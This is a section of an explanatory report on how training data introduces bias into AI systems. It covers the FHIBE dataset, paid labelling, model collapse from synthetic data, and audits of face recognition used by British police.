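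The vendors had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage for the time the work was expected to take, and the median person photographed earned 12 times that minimum. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money.

Consent and good pay did not make the dataset representative. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers of people from 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but it got too few older people and too many people of African and Asian ancestry. The table compares where the dataset's images came from with where the images in FACET and MIAP came from. MIAP is a labelled part of the scraped Open Images collection, and the figures for both FACET and MIAP are estimates.

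| Origin of images | FHIBE (made to order) | FACET (licensed) | MIAP (scraped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 49.8% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| North America | 6.0% | 7.7% | 42.8% |
| *Low-income countries, in any region* | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

FHIBE's large share of African participants is useful because other datasets have so few. Yet people in the poorest countries are almost absent from all three datasets. FHIBE participants had to pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Texas. CCv1, an earlier dataset collected with consent, was far narrower, with 3,011 participants from five American cities.

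Good pay may even have distorted the sample. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of strangers who fitted the description. Sony's staff removed 3,848 suspicious images, many of which they thought might have come from the web. These images were more likely than the rest to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them further reduced some groups that were already scarce. When the staff searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants, they found 14 of them and removed them too. This suggests that a few per cent of the participants they did not check may also be suspicious.

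The vendors delivered 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony rejected 6,868 of them for poor quality or for breaking its rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. Each image it released cost about $30 to collect, or about $74 including another $450,000 for checking, legal work and a data platform. Neither figure includes the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers.

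### What FHIBE found and what its licence allows

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. Results varied by model, but the models more often performed best on groups that were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on groups that were older, dark-skinned or of African ancestry.

FHIBE's detailed labels helped explain some of the gaps. One face detector did worse on men partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Models that judge whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to their more varied hairstyles. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the models less sensitive to hairstyle, rather than the obvious response of collecting more women's faces.

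They also tested two older general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP was more likely to associate people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what crime a person in a photograph had committed, it gave toxic answers more often about people of African or Asian ancestry and people with darker skin.

However, an audit's result can depend on how people took the photographs. Models detected people with darker skin more accurately in FHIBE and people with lighter skin more accurately in FACET. For one of these models, the researchers found no significant difference by skin tone in FHIBE when they looked only at pictures showing most of the body. FHIBE's participants also tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped pictures, so a high score on it may overstate how well they work on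 messier images.

Companies can use FHIBE for free, including for commercial products, but only to test models for bias or to develop ways of detecting and reducing it. According to Hutiri and Hoag, the terms forbid any other training, as well as attempts to identify participants or predict their race or gender. They also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools, including the face recognition software that police departments buy. If a participant withdraws, Sony removes the pictures and tells users to delete the old version, but this does not change models or publications that already used them.

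A company that uses FHIBE and finds a gap will usually have to get training data elsewhere. A million photographs at $10.75 each would cost nearly $11 million before any checking, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a way to collect data like this at the scale training needs.

### Google's face scans

In 2019, Google was trying to fix a similar gap in the face unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone, which it wanted to work for people of all skin tones. Workers from the staffing company Randstad gave people $5 gift cards in exchange for face scans. Former contractors alleged that they were told to look for people with darker skin, and to approach homeless people and students because the gift cards would appeal to them.

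One contractor said homeless people were chosen because they were the least likely to talk to the media, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). Contractors also said they called the scan a "selfie game" and pressed people to sign the consent form without reading it.

Accounts differ on how much Google knew. According to the Resource Centre's summary, Google managers directed the workers to target people with darker skin. But The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* cites a source who said no Google manager was present when Randstad sent contractors to find Black homeless people in Atlanta. Google said its goal was a fair and secure feature and suspended the programme, as The Next Web reported in *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel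 4’s facial recognition* (2019).

If the allegations are true, the paperwork could still have looked good, with a signed form and a payment for every scan and many dark-skinned faces, even though the consent would have meant little. The sample would also have matched the phone's users poorly, because homeless people and students don't represent everyone with dark skin.

### Who labels the data

Paid labels can introduce bias even when the right people are in a dataset. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people with a range of backgrounds and political views to rate how toxic various texts were. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would learn the same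 bias.

Developers of chatbots also buy preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. In a common method, developers train a second model to give each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The scoring formula has no term for who the rater is, so the scores reflect the average opinion of whoever the vendor hired. Suppose 80% of one group prefers answer A and 70% of another group prefers answer B. If the chatbot's users come equally from both groups, 55% of them prefer A. But if 90% of the raters come from the second group, only 35% of the ratings favour A, and the chatbot learns to give answer B.

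*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of mismatch by comparing language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained with human feedback tended to answer more like liberal, educated and wealthier people. No model represented people over 65 well. The models are now old, and the comparison can't separate the influence of the raters' own opinions from that of their instructions or the original training text.

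The choice of vendor can affect even labels that seem factual. For FHIBE, Sony had each vendor label the same 70 images three times, using different people each time. For attributes such as hair type, pose and setting, agreement was above 80% within a vendor but only 70% between vendors. Agreement on the outlines of bodies and faces was above 90% both within and between vendors, so the choice of vendor mattered mainly for labels that require more judgement.

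Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One said that local people who knew the architecture labeled building styles much better. Another had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even at $75 or $100 an hour.

Some also objected to the common practice of settling disagreements by majority vote. If 30% of raters find a post offensive and 70% don't, the post is labeled inoffensive, and a model trained on that label gets no information about the disagreement.

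### What buyers can find out

Buyers could correct for some of these biases if they knew who the annotators were, but vendors often won't tell them. Some of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed could not get annotators' locations or demographic details. One was told that pay had been adjusted for each country but couldn't see the confidential figures. Asking annotators about some personal characteristics may also be illegal in some countries.

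Sometimes the vendor also lacks the demographic data needed to test for bias. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people, most of them at technology companies, about getting this data. Most companies that collected their own data had people's age and gender, but few had race unless they worked in employment, healthcare or sometimes finance. One interviewee said that people asked, "Where's race?" whenever the company assessed a product for bias. Firms that sold to other businesses had very little sensitive data.

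Catherine Tucker told Becker's Hospital Review in *Data-driven targeted ad campaigns may not be more successful than randomized outreach* that advertisers who buy profiles from brokers also have little chance of judging how accurate they are.

A customer with enough money and persistence can learn more. Sony asked its vendors for their minimum pay rates and compared those rates with official wage figures. It also released the demographic details that annotators chose to give, linked to their labels, so other researchers can check whether different groups labelled the images differently.

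Alice Xiang, who led Sony's FHIBE project, told AIhub that the company's requests were much more complicated than anything the vendors had dealt with before (*Interview with Alice Xiang*, 2025). Sony hired its own specialists to inspect every batch after the vendors had checked it, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). Sony still could not confirm participants' ages or pronouns, and could not always tell whether the person who sent in a photograph was the person in it.

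## What happens to bias when models train on synthetic data?

A developer who can't find or buy enough data can generate it with a model. This avoids the cost of photographers, raters and consent forms, and the developer can produce any number of examples. But the generator learned from scraped, purchased or institutional data, and it can pass on the biases in that data. The way developers sample text from a generator can also make rare groups appear even less often than in the original data, and this loss can build up when each new model trains on the previous one's output.

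### How a generator passes on bias

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose 20% of the surgeons in the training text are women. If the model has learned this accurately, about 20% of the surgeon biographies it writes will be about women. A second model trained on those biographies will learn roughly the same share, along with the first model's way of describing women surgeons.

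A generator can also supply labels. If a developer uses one to rate résumés and then trains a screening tool on those ratings, they play the same role as the managers' decisions in the earlier hiring example.

So far the bias has only been copied. It can grow because developers often adjust the probabilities before picking, using a setting called temperature. If the model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$, the program picks it with probability

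$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour likely options, which tends to make text more coherent but less varied.

With two options, this formula raises the odds to the power $1/T$, which is 1.25 at a temperature of 0.8. A group with a 20% share has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and $0.25^{1.25}$ is about 0.177, which is a share of 15%. If a second model learns this output exactly and generates text at the same temperature, the share falls to 10%. With a third model trained the same way, it falls to 6%.

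Each model learns its training data perfectly, so the whole loss comes from the sampling. At a temperature of 1, the group would stay at about 20%. If the program always picked the most likely option, the group would disappear in one step.

The example is idealized. Real programs apply temperature to each small piece of text, not to a person's group, so the loss could be larger or smaller. But the general point agrees with Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops*, which found that bias amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Image generators can have a similar problem. *Fairness in generative modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that kinds of faces that are rare in the data typically become even rarer in the output.

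### Model collapse

A group can also disappear by chance, even at a temperature of 1. Suppose one document in 1,000 is written in a particular dialect, and a perfect model generates 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them will be in that dialect. If that happens, a new model trained only on those documents will have no examples of the dialect, and neither will any later model in the chain.

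*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this kind of decline model collapse. Models first lose rare cases, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The paper shows that if each model in a chain learns perfectly from a fixed number of the previous model's outputs, the chain will end up producing only one kind of output. The chance that a given kind takes over equals its share of the original data, so a group with a 20% share would have an 80% chance of vanishing.

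For a large group, this would take a very long time. With two groups and 1,000 records per generation, it would take about 1,000 generations on average. Low sampling temperatures act much faster, and so do the errors that real models make because they can't represent or learn their data exactly.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test articles, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of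 jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

The model generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which resembles using a low temperature, so chance was not the only cause of the decline.

Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases often matter to marginalised groups. Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly predicts in Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* that if people from minority groups express things differently, that kind of text will show up less and less. This is plausible, but the Wikipedia experiment didn't measure results for any group of people.

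### Keeping the human data

In the main version of that experiment, each model's output replaced the previous training data. When Shumailov and colleagues instead kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that it is unrealistic to assume that synthetic data will replace older data, because old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, errors on the original kind of story rose with each generation, and rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell.

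Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers gave the replacement chain equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. Its models still got worse, though more slowly.

They explain the difference with a chain of simple linear models. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulates, generation $i$ adds an amount proportional to $1/i^2$. The sum

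$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots$$

never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded however long the chain gets. With larger but purely synthetic datasets, the terms shrink only as $1/i$, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

However, a limit on average error doesn't guarantee that a small group keeps its share. The table again uses the 20% group and a temperature of 0.8. In the last column, each model adds the same amount of text to a growing dataset, and the next model trains on the whole dataset.

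| Model | Group's share of output if new data replaces old | Group's share of output if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 9.1% |

Accumulation greatly slows the loss, but the group's share keeps shrinking because the original data makes up less and less of the total. If real data always made up half of the training set, the group's share of that set would settle at about 15%.

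Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained image generators on photographs of celebrities' faces. The pictures eventually all looked the same with replacement. With accumulation, they still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, and errors rose slowly, unlike in the language models.

Later work supports keeping human data but suggests that accumulating synthetic data alongside it can reduce performance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research showing that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, the final model does worse than one trained only on real data.

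### Five rounds of synthetic biographies

These studies mostly measured general quality. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) asked whether bias gets worse before general quality does. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it first on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and then on five rounds of synthetic biographies.

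The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography after reading three real examples from the same profession. The researchers also used two training regimes. In the recursive regime, each round continued training the model from the previous round. In the other regime, each round restarted training from the same earlier model but used new biographies from the latest model.

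To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession $c$, they calculated the true positive rate (TPR) for men and for women, in this case the share whose profession the model identified correctly. They then combined the 28 gaps into one score:

$$\text{gap score} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\left(\text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}.$$

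A score of zero means there is no gap in any profession. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it also gives the largest gaps most of the weight.

After training on human text alone, the model had a gap score of 13.18 percentage points. It chose the right profession 80.1% of the time and scored 42.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. The table shows the results of further training. The last row is a comparison in which the model trained on the human biographies for four more rounds.

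| Training after the first round | Gap score after one more round | Highest gap score | Final gap score | Final accuracy on professions | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Recursive, few-shot | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 | 71.7% | 24.6% |
| Restarted, seeded | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 78.0% | 39.1% |
| Restarted, few-shot | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 81.8% | 37.3% |
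| Human text only | 12.57 | 12.57 | 12.57 | 74.3% | 34.6% |

In the recursive seeded run, about two-thirds of the net increase in the squared gaps came from attorneys and nurses. The gap for attorneys grew from 20 to 49 points in men's favour, as the model increasingly gave female attorneys the alternative label, "paralegal". The gap for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in women's favour, as the model increasingly labelled male nurses as physicians.

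This mechanism differs from the shrinking group in the temperature example. The opening of a biography often reveals the person's gender, so seeded generation probably kept the numbers of men and women fairly stable. The change was more likely in how the model wrote about them.

### Did fairness fail first?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before other signs of model collapse appear. The first round of synthetic data supports this. The gap score rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in all four runs, while the MMLU score fell by at most 1.6 points.

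Later rounds fit the claim less well. In the recursive seeded run, the gap score rose most in round four, from 15.90 to 20.37, but the MMLU score had already fallen from 42.1% to 35.5% by the end of round three.

The researchers also stress that perplexity improved in that run, from 16.07 to 10.55, while the gap grew. But they measured perplexity on the text used for training in each round, so it can improve simply because the text has become more predictable or because the model has trained on similar text before. Perplexity also improved, from 16.07 to 12.01, when the model trained again on the human biographies.

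The MMLU score also fell by 7.6 points in the human-only run, so much of the general decline probably came from repeated training on a small set of biographies. But the gap score in that run stayed between 11.3 and 13.2, which suggests that synthetic text caused the rise in the other runs. In both restarted runs, the gap grew even though the MMLU score held up better than it did with human text. The gap and the general decline therefore look like separate effects, and a growing gap may not be an early warning of collapse.

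A low gap score can be misleading, because a model that guessed every profession at random would have no gender gap. In the recursive few-shot run, for example, the score ended at 13.45, almost back where it started, but accuracy had dropped to 71.7% and the MMLU score was no better than guessing.

Some of the movement between rounds is probably chance. In the restarted seeded run, the gap for people who worked as models went from 46 points in favour of men to 12 points in favour of women in a single round. Other measures of bias moved in different directions. In the recursive seeded run, the score on the SoFA benchmark doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The score on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype, rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%.

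### Mixing biased synthetic data with real data

Developers usually mix synthetic data with real data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture to study "bias inheritance", in which a model picks up, and sometimes amplifies, the biases in synthetic data. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated its own extra training data. For the gender experiments, they trained it on 3,600 biographies from six professions, with biased synthetic biographies making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data.

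The researchers deliberately prompted most of this bias. Some prompts specified a person's gender, age or culture, while others implied them with a name. The most pointed prompts described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". The experiment therefore shows what biased synthetic data can do to a model, but not how much bias ordinary synthetic data contains.

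Training on the biased data made the model more accurate at identifying men's professions and less accurate at identifying women's, whatever the type or amount of bias. Prompts that compared two people were more harmful than prompts that described one. The model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was generally larger for men.

Li and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt that asked only for a 100-word biography of someone in a given profession. This prompt led to the widest disparities in a test where the model had to pick one of eight names for a job, even though the model had responded to it with more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture. Having more women in the synthetic data didn't ensure equal treatment.

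The researchers repeated the process for several rounds, each time mixing the neutral synthetic biographies half and half with real ones. Despite the real data, the recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually fell for both.

A larger experiment had the opposite result. Li and colleagues took 89,600 real biographies, replaced half of them with biased synthetic ones, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the mixture. The model's recommended salaries went down for men and up for women, and it picked women for jobs more often. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's earlier training had made the model favour underrepresented groups, and that the new data reinforced this. They didn't test that explanation, but it fits the résumé audits in which newer models favoured women.

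Li and colleagues tried three remedies: warning the model that a text might be biased, masking words that revealed a person's group, and training the model to represent synthetic and real text more similarly. Each helped in some cases, but none worked across all tasks and kinds of bias.

### Feedback loops and equilibrium

Synthetic labels can cause a similar problem even when the examples are real. Suppose each model in a chain learns from the previous model's labels, but wrongly rejects 5% of the women that model labelled qualified. After ten models, only about 60% of the women originally labelled qualified would still be labelled that way. Each model would look 95% accurate for the women its predecessor labelled qualified, because it would be tested against those same labels.

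*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) simulated chains of classifiers and image generators in which each model learns from its predecessors' output. It also modelled people leaving a service that works badly for them, which removes their data from the next training set. When both classifiers and generators learned from their predecessors on a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely. Performance and fairness could get worse even when the original dataset was unbiased. Choosing training batches that represented every group reduced the harm.

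Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, concluded by contrast that bias moves towards a level typical of the model, which they put at 0.11 to 0.13, instead of growing without limit. They started with 50 instructions, such as one to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had Google's Gemma-2-2b-it write five new ones from each. After three generations, they had 6,250. They ran this with three levels of gender bias in the starting instructions.

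That figure is the share of instructions whose embeddings are much closer to those of typical "male" instructions than to those of typical "female" ones, or the reverse. Kattamuri and colleagues also counted stereotyped pairings, such as "nurse" with "she", as a share of all instructions that mentioned gender, but the two measures gave conflicting results.

| Starting bias | Embedding measure, start to end | Stereotyped pairings, start to end |
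|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 | 0.200 to 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 | 0.467 to 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 | 0.542 to 0.535 |

The evidence for an equilibrium is weak. On the embedding measure, bias in the high-bias run was falling but still ended well above the supposed equilibrium, and the low-bias run started with only four biased instructions out of 50. Stereotyped pairings increased in two of the three runs and barely changed in the third.

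Even if the equilibrium is real, it doesn't contradict the studies that found growing bias. Kattamuri and colleagues repeatedly prompted the same model without retraining it, so its output could drift towards what that model usually writes. In the other studies, training on biased output changed the next model, which could then produce output with more bias.

The experiments suggest that synthetic data shifts a model towards the generator's leanings. These leanings often match old stereotypes, as with the attorneys and nurses, but post-training can reverse them, as may have happened with GPT-4o-mini. Developers can also use a generator to fill gaps in the training data, for example by requesting more examples of a rare group.

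### From small models to current ones

The collapse experiments used language models with at most 125 million parameters, and the biography study used one with 500 million. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently. They also didn't filter poor examples out of the synthetic text, which developers might do, and their biographies contained only about two million tokens. These experiments show that synthetic data can amplify bias, but not how much it does so in a large commercial model.

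The best evidence on a larger scale concerns performance, not bias. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model, which rephrased existing web pages and wrote textbooks from scratch.

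A mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary web text worked best. With large amounts of training data, this mixture let models reach the same loss on test text 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse.

Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures that included synthetic textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The study covered only one generation of synthetic data, so it couldn't show whether small losses build up over several generations. The web text also had a wider vocabulary than the synthetic text, which is consistent with synthetic data losing rare material.

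Synthetic data is now common in the training of large models. Microsoft used synthetic textbooks to train its Phi models, and Meta has described a separate training stage that uses synthetic reasoning data. GPT-6 Astra comes at the end of a chain of models trained partly on their predecessors' output. The chains in these experiments therefore have real counterparts, although the real models are also trained on fresh web pages and paid human work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a recent textbook, lists both model collapse and bias amplification among the risks of generated data.

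To estimate how synthetic data affects bias in a model like GPT-6 Astra, outsiders would need to know how much of its training data is synthetic, how its developers sampled and filtered that data, and how the model would have behaved without it. They would also need to know what the data is for, since a million synthetic maths problems probably teach a model less about women and men than a million synthetic biographies do.

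Rephrasing may remove dialects from training data. Kang and colleagues prompted their generator to rewrite web pages in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's. A page in African American English that passed every filter could therefore keep its subject matter but come out in standard English. The experiment measured how well models predicted test text overall and did not test for this loss.

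## Which people do deployed systems serve worse?

Audits of face recognition, speech recognition and chest X-ray software have all found that the software works less well for some groups. Linking these gaps to training data is harder than finding them. Researchers can inspect the data behind many X-ray models, but companies that sell face recognition rarely reveal their training data.

### Early tests of face software

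*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The test used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. The companies later narrowed these gaps. The companies had not published their training data, so the paper could report only the makeup of two public collections of faces, which were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned.

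Guessing gender is a different task from face recognition, which compares two pictures and estimates whether they show the same person. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to look for similar gaps in face recognition.

In 2019, NIST published the results of testing 189 face recognition algorithms on 18 million pictures. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm wrongly matches pictures of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. It was highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matters, because Chinese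 developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, although NIST did not examine anyone's training data. NIST has continued to test newer algorithms and publish their error rates by sex, age and region of birth.

### How British police search for a face

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a phone. Software from Cognitec scores each stored face for similarity and returns the highest-scoring faces as possible matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer then check these matches, and police are supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

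The threshold is the lowest score a face can have and still appear in the results. With a high threshold, the software returns few wrong people but misses more of the right ones. With a low threshold, it does the reverse. Testers therefore measure two rates:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anyone at all when the person is *not* in the database.

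The false positive rate also depends on the size of the database. If each comparison with a wrong face has an independent chance $p$ of scoring above the threshold, a search of $N$ faces has a false positive rate of

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If comparisons were independent, a rate of 2.7% with 180,000 faces would become about 24% with 1.8 million. Real comparisons aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but a larger database gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

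### What the laboratory found

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the Cognitec software. The laboratory published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. It used photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

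Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The gaps between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold. In the table, "found" means the true positive identification rate and "false" means the false positive identification rate.

| Group | Found, threshold 0.9 | Found, threshold 0.8 | False, threshold 0.9 | False, threshold 0.8 | False, threshold 0.7 |
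|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

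At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the right person about equally often in every group, but it returned false matches much more often in searches for Asian people and Black women. The false positive rate also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. At 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of White people and 2.1% of Asian people.

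The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, and their 9.9% rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The rate for White women was so low that a few more false matches would have greatly changed the ratio between Black and White women. Still, the difference between Black women and Black men is too large to attribute to chance.

A false match mainly affects someone who is already in the database and could become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if the search pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates, although they made up about 1% of arrests. Asian men would be 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and White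 men 29%, compared with 69%.

These shares would differ in the real database, which does not have equal numbers of people from each group. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who is wrongly returned as a match more than the software's own bias does. Policing decisions therefore also affect who is wrongly returned, because they influence both whose pictures police search for and whose faces are stored.

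### Why police wanted a lower threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

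According to the council's documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias but also had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software would find a person who was in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reached 99% only at 0.8. This suggests police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the ethnic gaps in false matches were large.

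The police had a reasonable concern. The laboratory's pictures were all in focus and showed the whole face, while a picture from a security camera may be blurred or taken from above. The laboratory warned that scores can change with image quality, so a threshold that works for good pictures could reject many correct matches for bad ones. But the fall from 56% to 14% isn't enough to judge the tradeoff, because it doesn't show how many of the lost leads would have identified the right person and how many would have sent officers after the wrong one.

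Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office said in its defence that people check every match. These checks should catch some errors, but the laboratory tested only the software, so we can't tell from its results how many.

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

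The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Meanwhile, the police inspectorate had been urging forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition searches (*UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, Biometric Update).

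### The replacement

The Home Office bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested it on the same photographs for the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). At thresholds between 3052 and 3981, it found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches. (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

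A perfect score can mean that the test was too easy to reveal a gap, so the results outside that range are more informative. When the threshold was low enough to give an overall false positive rate of 5%, the only significant difference was by age. The Cognitec software had large ethnic gaps even at an overall rate of 2.7%, so the new algorithm seems less biased. At a very high threshold, however, the new algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women.

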